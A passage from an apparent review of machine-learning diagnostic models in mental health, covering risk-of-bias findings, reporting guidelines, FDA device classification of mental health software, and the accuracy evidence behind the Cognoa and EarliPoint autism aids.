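The figure for internal validation is low even though three-quarters of the models had some form of it. Many teams split their data once at random, which wastes data and estimates performance less reliably than cross-validation. Of the 110 cross-validated models, only 25 met the reviewers' standard for preventing leakage from tuning and predictor selection.

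Meehan and colleagues could compare the AUC in the original sample with the AUC in an external validation sample for 49 models, and 38 of them performed worse in the external sample. Of the 11 that did not, only four had been externally validated with more than 100 cases. The reviewers also rated 48 of 70 external validation analyses at high risk of bias.

Researchers had studied only one model, a psychosis risk calculator, in practice. Those studies gave early evidence that a health service could run the software and that clinicians would act on it, but they did not establish that patients fared better.

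### Does almost everything deserve a "high" rating?

A method that puts 94.5% of models in the same category is little help in choosing between them. Meehan and colleagues concede that rating each study by its worst domain may be too pessimistic. A simple calculation supports this concern. If each of the four domains independently had a 30% chance of a high-risk rating, 76% of studies would be rated high risk overall, even though most domains in most studies were acceptable.

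In their review, however, 283 of the 291 models rated at high risk were at high risk in the analysis domain, so at most eight owed their rating solely to another domain. These ratings were not mostly borderline, since the median was only about four cases per candidate predictor.

A more specific complaint is that PROBAST's questions on sample size and predictor selection were written with regression in mind. Some machine-learning methods have built-in protection against overfitting, so a reviewer who applies regression thresholds to them may penalise them unfairly. Meehan and colleagues accept this in principle but point out that there is little evidence that machine learning works better than regression with small samples.

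Risk-of-bias ratings also depend heavily on how a review treats external validation. *A review of the application of digital phenotyping*, which covers the prediction of depression around childbirth from phones and wearables, rated any model without external validation at high risk of bias unless it came from a large dataset with internal validation. In a young field, this rule can put most studies at high risk regardless of the rest of their methods. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a neurology review, takes a sensible approach by reporting the risk of bias with and without the external-validation question, and separately stating the proportion of studies that had an external test. Reviews in mental health could do the same with little extra work.

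Risk-of-bias ratings help predict how models will perform on new people. Across medicine, models at low risk of bias typically lose about 1% of their discrimination when tested on new people, compared with about 12% for models at high risk. The low-risk group is small, because about 95% of models across medicine are also at high risk. Psychiatry is therefore probably no worse than other specialties in this respect. A high-risk rating is best read as a warning that the published accuracy is unreliable, not as proof that the model is useless. Prospective users can learn more from the domain ratings and the reasons behind them than from the overall label.

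### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

The newer reviews cover narrower subjects, and their ratings differ greatly. Zhang and Zhang reviewed depression detection from text. *Machine Learning for Autism Spectrum Disorder Prediction* (Alkhaibari and Dong, 2026) covers autism models that use brain scans, EEG, eye tracking or photographs of faces. *Risk Prediction Models for the Onset of Mental Health Disorders* (2026), a conference abstract, covers models that forecast depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder or psychosis in people under 30.

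| Review | Literature covered | Size | Method | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meehan and colleagues | To September 2020 | 308 models | PROBAST | 94.5% high |
| Zhang and Zhang | To December 2025 | 15 models | Reviewers' own five domains | 7 low, 6 unclear, 2 high |
| Alkhaibari and Dong | Mainly 2021–2024 | 26 studies | PROBAST, adapted | 0 low, 9 unclear, 17 high |
| *Risk Prediction Models for the Onset of Mental Health Disorders* | To October 2025 | 14 models | PROBAST | Low overall |

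The text models appear to do well largely because Zhang and Zhang used different criteria to assess them. The median sample was 110 people, about half of them depressed in a typical study, and every model relied on some form of cross-validation. Reviewers using PROBAST would probably have rated most of the models at high risk of bias on sample size alone.

A larger review of the same subject shows how narrow the evidence is. For *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) searched databases in March 2024, added papers by hand in September 2025, and included 129 results from 123 publications. Of these, 73 used the same family of datasets, the best known of which contains 189 interviews conducted by a virtual agent and labelled with questionnaire scores. When dozens of teams tune their models on the same few hundred people, some of the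 apparent progress will come from fitting those people. For a good quality rating, Fisher and colleagues required at least 100 participants, reasonably balanced groups and a validated measure of depression, which could be a questionnaire. They also describe cross-validation as testing on an "external sample", though most statisticians would call it internal validation.

Studies of social media posts meet these standards less well. In *Bias-Aware Systematic Review of AI-Based Mental Health Detection Using Social Media*, Sinag and Babaran-Sinag used PRISMA and PROBAST(+AI) to review 308 studies from 2015 to 2025. They report an absence of external validation and inconsistent reporting of class imbalance and even of which platform the posts came from. Most of the studies focused on depression and used posts from Twitter/X and Reddit.

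Alkhaibari and Dong describe the risk of bias in autism studies as mainly "unclear", although they rated 17 of the 26 studies at high risk. One of the nine studies they rated unclear reported 100% accuracy from structural brain scans, which they suspect reflects overfitting. Of the eight studies they list under feature selection, only one had an external validation. Their adaptations of PROBAST were also generous in places. For instance, PROBAST asks whether the person making the diagnosis knew the predictors, and they considered this question not directly applicable to machine learning. That seems wrong, because a clinician who has already seen a child's scan or eye-tracking results may be swayed by them, whatever algorithm analyses the data later. PROBAST+AI keeps the question.

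Onyango, Wanjiku and Oketch (2026), in *Machine Learning Models for Early Autism Spectrum Disorder Detection*, searched as late as 29 July 2026 and found 237 eligible reports. They did not give firm ratings across this literature because they had only abstracts for many of the reports, and abstracts seldom reveal leakage or missing data. Their paper is therefore a weak source on bias, but it does cite an autism model, based on medical and background information, whose AUC fell from 0.895 in development to 0.790 in independent validation.

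The favourable verdict on onset models is harder to explain. The reviewers included only externally validated models, which by Meehan and colleagues' count would exclude four-fifths of the field. But this selection can't fully explain the verdict, because Meehan and colleagues also rated many external validations at high risk. The newer reviewers may have found better studies or applied PROBAST more leniently, and the overall verdict alone does not show which. Even among the models they included, far fewer performed well in external than in internal validation, and the AUCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.92.

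By contrast, *Risk prediction models for depression in cancer survivors* rates every included study at high risk of bias. The reasons are too few cases per predictor, variables chosen by testing each one separately for significance, continuous measurements cut into categories, and no check of calibration, all of which would have been familiar in 2020.

### Has anything improved?

Meehan and colleagues thought methods had become more robust over the two decades they covered, and a few models had by then been tested externally several times. The best recent studies, such as Richter and colleagues' external validation, go further.

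There is no comparable evidence that the typical study has improved. The newer reviews use different rating methods and cover different kinds of model, so their percentages cannot be compared directly with the 2020 figure. External validation is the easiest practice to compare, and it remains rare. In 2020, one in five models had been externally validated, compared with none of the 15 text models and one of the eight autism studies that focused on feature selection. Research on text models and autism may simply be less mature than research on the questionnaire and clinical-record models that made up most of the earlier review.

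It is also too early to judge the new guidelines from these reviews. TRIPOD+AI appeared in April 2024 and PROBAST+AI in March 2025, while nearly all the autism studies date from 2021 to 2024. Teams that published in 2025 had often collected their data and chosen their methods years earlier.

### Measuring adherence

*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, published online in December 2025 and in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* in March 2026, gives reviewers a consistent way to score reporting and track it over time. It breaks the guideline into 37 main items and 136 smaller elements, with scoring rules for each, some of them automated. Separate versions cover studies that develop a model, evaluate one, or do both. The rules update a 2019 tool for the original TRIPOD and were refined in a pilot test.

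The paper provides a tool for scoring studies but does not report how psychiatric studies score. For now, the available figures come from improvised scales. Zhang and Zhang scored their text models with a TRIPOD checklist adapted for language research, and the average was 13.9 points, with a range of 9 to 19. Their article gives the checklist's length as 21 items in one place and 27 in another, so the average is either 66% or 51%, an ambiguity that a standard tool would help avoid.

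They also found that better-reported models performed better, and that reporting scores accounted for 71% of the variation between models. Models with clinicians' diagnoses as labels averaged 15.4 points for reporting, compared with 12.1 for those with questionnaire labels, and were also more accurate. Teams with the money to pay for clinical interviews may do several things better, so the correlation doesn't show that good reporting makes a model accurate.

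Another limitation of any total score is that a paper can report 90% of the elements and still omit how the researchers determined who had depression, which would matter more than everything else on the list. Reviewers should publish results for individual items as well as the total.

### Do guidelines change what researchers do?

Publishing a guideline has not been enough to ensure good reporting. The 2015 version of TRIPOD already recommended that authors explain their sample size. About 70% of the studies in Meehan and colleagues' review, roughly 160, were published after that, in the five years before the review. Only 19 studies in the whole review reported considering the number of cases per predictor, so even if all 19 were recent, they would make up only 12% of the recent studies.

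A journal's endorsement of a reporting guideline does little if nobody checks manuscripts against it. Moons and colleagues suggest that journals recommend or require a completed PROBAST+AI assessment with systematic reviews, and that peer reviewers use the tool on new models, but they offer no data on whether this works. The most relevant evidence is that Sounack and colleagues found a higher rate of code sharing among papers citing TRIPOD+AI. That difference may reflect more conscientious authors rather than the guideline itself, and code sharing is only one item, which is easy to check. A compulsory checklist may not lead a team to recruit more patients or test calibration, because authors fill it in after the study is over.

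A journal could test whether it helps to have an editor compare the checklist with the manuscript. It would randomly assign submissions to that check or to its usual process, and blinded assessors would then score the published papers. Funders and ethics committees would probably have to act earlier to influence study design, while a team can still change its sample size. Moons and colleagues propose roles for both.

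Automated checking could make reporting standards less work to enforce. Sounack and colleagues used a language model to look for shared code in thousands of papers. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* used ChatGPT to help find relevant passages and draft PROBAST+AI judgements, and two people then reviewed every assessment. Fisher and colleagues checked their extracted data with NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents. These methods can help reviewers read faster, but none of them tests whether authors write better papers when they know that software will check them. Authors could also use the same software to write sentences that satisfy the checker.

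### The risk of box-ticking

Critics worry that checklists become a formality in which authors enter a page number beside each item, editors file the form, and the study is no better. The wording of some guidelines makes this easy, because authors can satisfy certain items by stating that they took no action.

Even grudging disclosure lets other people find a study's faults. None of the studies in Meehan and colleagues' review stated its number of cases per predictor, but the reviewers could estimate it for 238 of the 308 models because the papers gave the number of cases and the number of predictors. Without those two numbers, the reviewers could not have detected the most common flaw in the field, which is having too few cases per predictor.

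Missing information can exclude a study from the evidence altogether. Zhang and Zhang set aside papers that used non-standard depression labels or public datasets, which left 60. They then had to drop 49 of these because the papers did not report enough information to calculate an effect size.

The worry about box-ticking is a good reason to check the answers rather than abandon the checklist. An editor with little time would probably learn more from verifying four facts than from collecting a form with all 52 subitems ticked: how many participants had the condition, how many predictors the team tried, whether anyone's data appeared in both training and testing, and whether there is a calibration plot.

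## When does US law treat mental health software as a medical device?

Reporting guidelines apply to any published study of a diagnostic model, but FDA requirements apply only to products that count as medical devices, and the agency chooses not to enforce them for many of those. A company can therefore sell some mental health software in the United States without showing the FDA any evidence that it works. Whether it can depends mainly on what the company claims, what data the software analyses and who sees the result.

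### The definition and its exclusions

Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device is an instrument, machine or similar article intended to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. Products intended to affect the structure or function of the body also count, unless they work mainly by chemical action or through metabolism, as drugs do. Software can meet this definition without any hardware of its own.

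In December 2016, Congress added section 520(o), which excludes five kinds of software function. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a set of FDA webinar slides, list them as:

- administrative support for a health care facility
- encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, unrelated to any disease
- electronic patient records
- transfer, storage, conversion or display of data
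- some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps clinicians make decisions about patients.

The lifestyle and decision-support exclusions matter most for mental health. They apply to individual functions rather than whole products, so one app can contain both an unregulated diary and a regulated diagnostic test. The government can cancel an exclusion, after a public comment period, if it finds that a function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

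### How the FDA infers intended use

The FDA judges a company's intent from outward evidence. Its briefing paper for the November 2025 advisory committee lists three kinds: what the company says, how it designed the product, and the circumstances in which it distributes the product. Labels, advertisements, and remarks by sales staff all count. A company may also show its intent by knowingly offering a product for a use it never advertises.

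The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) gives the example of an app that switches on a phone's light. The app is not a device if the company sells it as a torch, but it may become one if the company promotes it to doctors for examining patients. Similarly, a reaction-time game sold as entertainment would probably not be a device. If the company sold the same game to paediatric clinics with a score labelled "ADHD likelihood", a disclaimer in the terms of use would be weak evidence that the game was not intended for diagnosis.

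### Three possible outcomes

Some mental health software does not meet the definition of a medical device. Some meets it but poses so little risk that the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. The FDA actively oversees the rest. The table gives the agency's examples.

| Outcome | Mental health examples |
|---|---|
| Not a device | An electronic copy of the DSM; daily motivational tips to reduce stress; a tool with which patients record their emotional state and share it with a clinician |
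| Enforcement discretion | A "skill of the day" for people with diagnosed depression, anxiety, PTSD or obsessive–compulsive disorder; reminders for people recovering from addiction; a symptom checklist that returns a list of possible conditions |
| Active oversight | Aids for diagnosing autism in children; computerised attention tasks used in assessing ADHD; computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders |

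Software for people with a serious disorder can still go without oversight, as in the "skill of the day" example. The users in that example already have a diagnosis, and an unhelpful breathing exercise is unlikely to hurt them.

Enforcement discretion is a policy, not a legal exemption. The FDA can change the policy, and its guidance binds neither the agency nor the public. Companies usually decide for themselves whether the policy covers their software. The NIH's *FDA's Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2024) advises them to document their reasoning in case a regulator asks about it.

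### Four criteria for decision support

Software that advises clinicians is not a device if it meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets in detail.

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements for a medical purpose. A single blood pressure reading is acceptable, but a continuous heart recording is not.
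2. It works with medical information of the kind that clinicians discuss with each other or with patients, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines. Accepted sources must support the information's relevance to care.
3. It gives a health care professional recommendations, such as a list of possible diagnoses, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

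Criterion 1 excludes most of the newer diagnostic tools because they analyse voices, faces, eye movements or brain scans. A program is much more likely to qualify if it compares symptoms entered by a psychologist with the DSM-5 criteria and lists the disorders that might fit. Two tools for the same disorder can differ in legal status because of their inputs, even if the one that is exempt from review is less accurate.

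To meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that companies describe the intended patients, the required inputs, the development data and the validation results in plain language. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. Much of this overlaps with TRIPOD+AI, but it is written for the clinician using the product. The FDA makes no exception for proprietary software, so a company that keeps this information secret will have difficulty claiming the exclusion.

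Software that supports urgent decisions also fails Criterion 4, because clinicians have too little time to check the basis for its recommendations. The FDA is concerned that time pressure worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestion. Software that warned emergency staff of an imminent suicide attempt would probably be a device for this reason, even if it used only written notes.

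### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued drafts of this guidance in December 2017 and September 2019 and a final version in September 2022. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics of the 2022 version, including a senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, thought it imposed conditions not in the statute. The FDA replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026, then reissued the new one on 29 January to remove leftover references to time-critical decisions from two pages. The FDA still listed the new guidance as current in September.

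Those references were left over from the 2022 interpretation, under which support for a time-critical decision counted against software under Criterion 3. The FDA now considers urgency only under Criterion 4. The change makes little practical difference because software must still meet all four criteria.

The more important change is that the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements for software that gives a clinician only one option, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software still fails Criterion 3. For example, a program that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may show just one if the alternatives are highly improbable.

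Psychiatric software will seldom fit that description, because clinicians often disagree about diagnoses and many patients have several disorders. A company would struggle to argue that "major depressive disorder" was the only reasonable diagnosis for someone who might instead have PTSD or bipolar disorder.

*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the FDA issued this guidance and a companion document on wellness products without asking for public comment, which is unusual for more than minor changes. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

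### Software for patients, and the depression example

Congress limited the decision-support exclusion to software for health care professionals. The FDA includes in that group anyone whom a state licenses, registers or certifies to provide care, such as nurses, psychologists and clinical social workers. The same list of possible diagnoses could therefore be exempt when shown to a psychologist but count as a device when shown to a patient. This fits Criterion 4, because most patients can't check a diagnostic recommendation against the research. Software for patients may still qualify for enforcement discretion, as the symptom checklist does.

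Software for clinicians can also count as a medical device, as the FDA's depression example shows. The program searches a database of clinical studies and ranks authorised depression treatments for a patient, using the diagnosis and demographic details in the medical record. It identifies its inputs, its intended users and the patients it is for, and the decision is not urgent. But it does not provide the full study reports, identify the studies that best match the patient, or include considerations such as treatment warnings. The clinician therefore cannot check the ranking, so the FDA classes the software as a device.

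The guidance also describes a nearly identical program that ranks cancer drugs. That program supplies the full reports, a summary of each study's strength, the closest matches and the drugs' warnings, and the FDA does not consider it a device. The depression program could probably avoid being treated as a device too if it disclosed the same kinds of information, without changing its algorithm. The exclusion encourages disclosure but does not require the FDA to confirm that the rankings are sound.

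### Which wellness claims escape oversight

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, replaced the 2019 version. It covers low-risk products intended only for general wellness. Some wellness claims, such as managing stress or improving concentration, mention no disease. Others may name a chronic disease, but only to say that a healthy lifestyle "may help to reduce the risk of" it or "may help living well with" it. The link between the lifestyle and the disease must be generally accepted, for example in peer-reviewed research.

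| Claim | Within the wellness policy? |
|---|---|
| Plays music to help the user relax and manage stress | Yes |
| Tracks sleep, work and exercise, which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help the user live well with anxiety | Yes |
| Helps treat an anxiety disorder | No |
| Diagnoses or treats autism with a computer game | No |
| Treats an eating disorder such as anorexia | No |

A company could sell the same app to the same customers with either anxiety claim. A person with panic attacks may not notice the difference between help in "living well with" anxiety and treatment for it, but that difference determines whether the FDA intends to examine the product.

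The 2026 version also allows non-invasive sensors that estimate measurements such as heart rate variability. A wellness product may show trends and relate them to stress or recovery. It may also notify users that seeing a professional could help, as long as it does not name a condition, call the result abnormal, apply a clinical threshold or send continuing alerts to manage a disease. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) warns that the revision introduces ambiguities that may be hard to resolve in practice.

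The FDA considers a product low-risk if it does not pierce the skin, is not an implant, and does not use technology, such as a laser, that would endanger people without specific controls. None of these criteria directly addresses the consequences of a wrong answer from the product. The FDA accepts that an exercise tracker may be inaccurate but does not consider this a safety risk when the company makes no disease claim. That reasoning is less convincing for mental health, where someone with severe depression might take a good "mood score" as a reason not to seek help. The FDA also states that a product covered by this policy has not necessarily been shown to be safe or effective.

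### Four test cases

The following products are invented, and the FDA could reach a different view after seeing the full product and its marketing.

| Product | Likely status | Change that could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Mood diary | Not a device | It tells users that their entries indicate depression |
| Stress score from a watch | Wellness product | It claims to detect an anxiety disorder |
| Speech tool that tells a doctor "consistent with depression" | Device under active oversight | The company drops the medical purpose |
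| App that tells a user "you have ADHD" | Device under active oversight | It uses a symptom checklist to list possible conditions and advises when to see a clinician |

Users of the mood diary rate their mood each day, view a chart and can send it to a therapist. This closely resembles the FDA's example of patients recording their emotional state. If the app began interpreting the chart as a sign of depression, it would be diagnosing patients, a function the FDA actively oversees.

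A watch that converts heart rate variability into a stress score from 0 to 100 can remain a wellness product if the company describes the score only as a guide to stress and recovery. The FDA expects companies to validate readings that mimic clinical measurements, such as blood pressure, but a new stress scale may not mimic any measurement clinicians use. The company might then face less pressure to validate its score than a competitor that reports blood pressure.

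The speech tool fails Criterion 1 because it analyses a signal. The closest example in the decision-support guidance is software that diagnoses bronchitis or a sinus infection from the sound of people coughing or reciting sentences, which the FDA considers a device. The cautious phrase "consistent with" would not exempt the tool, since the FDA also classes software as a device when it only identifies a "possible" heart rhythm irregularity and recommends further tests. The enforcement policy for single answers doesn't cover the tool either, because it applies only to software that meets the other three criteria. Kintsugi, the voice-software company, told the FDA's advisory committee in November 2025 that it was preparing a De Novo request, the route to market for a new type of low-to-moderate-risk device.

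The company could replace the recording with a transcript, which might avoid the signal problem. But if the model relied on how often someone says "I", the company would still need accepted evidence that this frequency is relevant to care. The FDA gives no example that settles the question.

The ADHD app does not qualify for the decision-support exclusion because it gives a diagnosis to someone who is not a health care professional, and its diagnostic claim rules out the wellness policy. Removing the words "you have ADHD" might not exempt the app, because the FDA also regulates attention tasks for ADHD, even though they give no diagnosis.

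### The dispute over wellness labels

As of November 2025, the FDA had authorised fewer than 20 digital mental health devices, while tens of thousands of mental health apps were on the market. The agency acknowledges that most commercial products are wellness apps it has not reviewed, and that users may not know the difference.

Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) argues that many chatbot developers present their products as wellness or companionship tools to avoid device rules, although people use them for mental health support. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told the committee that the FDA's distinction is flawed because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis.

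At the same meeting, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the wellness chatbot Ash, argued that well-designed products can help people at low risk and that existing FDA policies already address the main dangers. He opposed overly prescriptive new rules and said that Ash repeatedly tells users it cannot diagnose them. But Andy Molnar, who also works in digital health, told the committee that confusion with unregulated wellness apps was holding back proven digital treatments.

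Hull's argument is persuasive for a mood diary, where the burden of a review would outweigh any harm the review could plausibly prevent. It is weaker for software that interprets symptoms or responds to distress, because the risk depends on who uses the software and how often the software is wrong. The FDA does not intend to enforce its adverse-event reporting rules for low-risk wellness products, so a lack of reported harm is poor evidence that such products are safe.

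RAPS's *Medical groups make recommendations* reports that Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association has proposed a public list of products that the FDA has cleared and those operating under enforcement discretion. Clinicians could then check an app before recommending it. The FDA could easily list the cleared products, but it would need a new way to find the others, since their makers generally do not have to tell the agency about them.

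## What evidence has the FDA accepted or asked for?

The evidence the FDA asks for before a device goes on sale depends on how risky it considers that type of device and whether a similar one is already on the market. For software that helps clinicians diagnose autism in children, the agency has accepted studies that compare the software's results with specialists' diagnoses. Its rules for this software set no minimum accuracy, and manufacturers have not had to show that children fare better when clinicians use it.

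### Risk classes and routes to market

The FDA sorts most devices into three classes. Makers of devices in every class must meet general controls, which include registering with the agency, running a quality system and reporting certain injuries and malfunctions. Class I devices carry the lowest risk, and most can go on sale without a review. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements for one type of device, such as a clinical study or a warning on the label. Class III devices carry the highest risk. The FDA's November 2025 briefing paper describes three routes to market for devices that need a review.

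| Route | Which devices | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Low to moderate risk, with a similar device already on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the existing one, called the predicate |
| De Novo | Low to moderate risk, with no predicate | General and special controls are enough to make the new type of device reasonably safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | High risk | The device is safe and effective in its own right, without comparison to a predicate |

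When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new device type, and later products can use the first device as their predicate. The first company's study can therefore influence what the FDA expects from that company's competitors.

Most digital mental health devices that the FDA has authorised are available only on prescription. A company that wants to sell directly to the public must show that people can use the device safely and effectively without a prescriber. Switching a cleared prescription device to over-the-counter sale would probably require a new submission.

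### Special controls for autism aids

The FDA (2022) published the order placing paediatric autism diagnosis aids in class II on 30 December 2022, about 19 months after it authorised the first one. The regulation, 21 CFR 882.1491, covers prescription devices intended as an aid in diagnosing autism in children. It has four special controls:

1. The maker must test the device clinically under the expected conditions of use. The test must evaluate sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values against a reference method of diagnosis.
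2. The maker must verify and validate the software, analyse its hazards, assess its cybersecurity and give a detailed technical description of the algorithm.
3. A usability assessment must show that the intended users can operate the device safely and correctly.
4. The labelling must explain how to interpret every output and summarise the clinical testing, including how the maker chose the cut-offs. It must also warn that the device is not a stand-alone diagnostic.

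Much of this overlaps with STARD-AI, but the technical description of the algorithm goes to the FDA rather than to the public. The controls do not cover calibration or results by subgroup, and they set no limit on how often the software may fail to give an answer, which mattered for the first device.

These controls do not apply to ADHD attention-task recorders, which measure attention but do not identify the disorder. The FDA has never classified the recorders, although makers still need 510(k) clearance. A company that claims only to measure attention has less reason to test sensitivity and specificity for ADHD. A clinician may still treat a poor score as a sign of the disorder, so buyers should ask whether anyone has tested that inference.

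### Cognoa's autism aid

Cognoa sent the FDA a De Novo request in November 2020, and the agency granted it on 2 June 2021. The product, later renamed Canvas Dx, is for children aged 18 to 72 months whose parent, caregiver or clinician is worried about their development. *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid*, the consultancy Innolitics' copy of the FDA's decision summary, describes how the product works.

A parent answers questions in a phone app and uploads videos of the child, trained analysts answer questions about the videos, and the child's clinician completes a third questionnaire. A machine-learning algorithm combines the answers into a number between 1 and 6. The result is "Positive for ASD" (autism spectrum disorder) if the number is above an upper threshold and "Negative for ASD" if it is below a lower one. If the algorithm cannot give a reliable answer, the clinician sees "No Result".

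Cognoa tested the device at 14 US sites on children who had not yet been diagnosed but whose development had worried someone. The study therefore avoided comparing obviously autistic children with healthy volunteers. It excluded children with epilepsy, a genetic condition such as fragile X, or any of several other medical problems, so the device may be unreliable for them.

The reference standard was the majority view of up to three specialists. One examined the child using the DSM-5 criteria. A second reviewed the medical history and a video of the examination. The first specialist had been told not to reveal any conclusion on the video. If the two disagreed, a third decided. None of them knew the software's result. This is a stronger standard than a single clinician's opinion, but all three specialists relied on the same examination. If a child was unusually withdrawn that day, all three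 could have made the same mistake.

Of 711 children enrolled, 425 completed both the device assessment and the specialist evaluation. The other 40% are missing from the analysis, including 160 who completed the device's questionnaires and videos but not the evaluation.

| Software's answer | Autism | No autism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| No result | 58 | 232 | 290 |
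| Total | 122 | 303 | 425 |

The software gave no result for 290 of the 425 children, or 68%. Among the other 135, its sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 79%. As in the hypothetical example under STARD-AI, these figures change greatly if the analysis includes all 425 children.

| How to treat "no result" | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude it | 98% | 79% |
| Count it as positive | 99% | 18% |
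| Count it as negative | 52% | 95% |
| Count it as a wrong answer | 52% | 18% |

Overall, the software gave a correct answer for 119 of the 425 children, or 28%.

Counting every "no result" as an error is too harsh if the clinician then refers the child for the usual evaluation, because the family has lost some time but nobody has been misled. Excluding those children is too generous, because a clinic cannot know in advance which children will get a result. The software gave a result for 52% of the autistic children and only 23% of the others. Autism was therefore much more common among children with a result (47%) than in the whole study (29%), which helped to raise the positive predictive value to 81%. If only 20% of the children with a result had autism, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 54%.

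A "no result" is not reassuring either, since one in five of the children who received it had autism.

Cognoa met its targets of a positive predictive value above 65% and a negative predictive value above 85%. The study's only objective for the "no result" rate was to measure it, so a high rate could not count as a failure.

When it announced the decision, the FDA acknowledged that a missing result could delay a diagnosis. It also reported false positives in 15 of 303 children without autism (5%), while the 79% specificity in the same announcement implies a false-positive rate of 21%. Both rates are correct, but they differ because only the 5% counts children who received no result.

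### EarliPoint and the use of a predicate

The FDA cleared a second autism aid, EarliTec's EarliPoint System, on 8 June 2022. A child aged 16 to 30 months watches short social videos while a camera tracks where the child looks. The software compares this with data from other children and classifies every child as having autism or not. It also produces three scores that stand in for established tests of social disability and of verbal and non-verbal ability.

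EarliTec's submission, also available from Innolitics, describes a study of 500 children at six US sites, of whom 475 had complete data. The reference standard was an expert clinician's diagnosis. EarliTec also recorded how certain the experts were of their diagnoses, which shows how much apparent accuracy depends on the difficulty of the case.

| Children | Number | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
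| All with complete data | 475 | 71% | 81% |
| Expert more than 80% certain | 335 | 78% | 85% |
| Expert 80% certain or less | 140 | 56% | 68% |

When the experts were less certain, the software agreed with them for 87 of 140 children (62%). Of those 140 children, 51% had an autism diagnosis, and a positive result raised the probability of a diagnosis only to 65%. Some of the apparent errors may have been the experts' mistakes, and the study provides no way to distinguish these from the software's. Still, it offers little evidence that the software helps with the children for whom a clinician would most want help.

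To use the 510(k) route, EarliTec had to show that its device, EarliPoint, was as safe and effective as Cognoa's. The two products work very differently, and their accuracy is hard to compare because Cognoa's often gives no result. EarliTec counted every "no result" as a wrong answer, which put Cognoa's sensitivity at 52% and its specificity at 18%. On that basis, it concluded that EarliPoint performed better. Compared with the figures from Cognoa's own analysis, EarliPoint's sensitivity was much lower and its specificity was similar.

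EarliTec's choice is defensible because EarliPoint gives every child an answer. But it shows that "substantially equivalent" can be applied flexibly when the two devices produce different kinds of output. A new test cleared through this route may not match its predicate on every measure.

EarliTec acknowledged that its device's performance differed by sex and by race or ethnicity, and wrote that the same was true of Cognoa's. It rated its software's level of concern "minor", while Cognoa rated its own "moderate". EarliTec's reason was that a flaw was unlikely to injure anyone. The FDA had already warned, however, that a wrong diagnosis could delay treatment or lead to the wrong treatment.

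### Clearances from 2023 to 2026

The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists six decisions on autism aids, two for Cognoa and four for EarliTec, including a June 2023 clearance for EarliTec's EarliPoint. The three most recent decisions changed how clinicians can use the products.

| Date | Product | Main change | New clinical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | EarliPoint | Use by any qualified clinician, not only in specialised centres | None |
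| April 2025 | Canvas Dx | A plan for future changes to the algorithm | None |
| March 2026 | EarliPoint | Use up to the age of 7, and a new "borderline" result | A study of older children |

A commercial database's page on Canvas Dx, *K243558*, also lists an October 2026 clearance for Neurora, an autism aid from Argus Cognitive.

When the FDA widened EarliPoint's use in March 2025, EarliTec presented the change as a clarification and relied on data from the original study of 475 children. The change could be more than a clarification, because positive results are less reliable where fewer children have autism. Almost half the children in the study had autism, and 76% of the positive results were correct. In a clinic where 20% of the children had autism, the same sensitivity and specificity would make only 48% of positive results correct. Accuracy might also differ among children with milder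 or less typical signs.

In April 2025, the FDA approved a predetermined change control plan for Canvas Dx that lets Cognoa retrain the algorithm and adjust its thresholds within agreed limits. The company hopes to give more children a result without lowering the predictive values. Its submission repeats the 2021 accuracy figures but misstates a confidence interval. It reports that the software gave a result for 31.76% of children, with an interval of 63.58% to 87.67%, which does not contain the estimate. The 2021 data imply an interval of about 27% to 36%.

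### How the "borderline" result changed EarliPoint's accuracy

EarliPoint gives each child a score, typically between −30 and +30. Scores of 0 or below are consistent with autism. Under the March 2026 clearance, scores above 0 and up to 3 are borderline, and the clinician should assess the child further. Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment* reproduces the company's summary of the evidence.

EarliTec first reanalysed the younger children from its original study, leaving out those whose experts were unsure of the diagnosis. The new category for borderline scores then removed 28 of the remaining 335 children from the accuracy calculation. The software correctly flagged 117 autistic children with or without the new category, but sensitivity rose from 78% to 85% because 12 of the children removed were autistic.

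The new study covered children from 31 months to 7 years old. Its main accuracy figures describe 369 of the 589 children with results, or 63%. EarliTec again excluded children whose experts were unsure of the diagnosis, 112 in this study, and the other 108 had borderline scores.

| How to treat a borderline result | Children | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude it | 369 | 77% | 79% |
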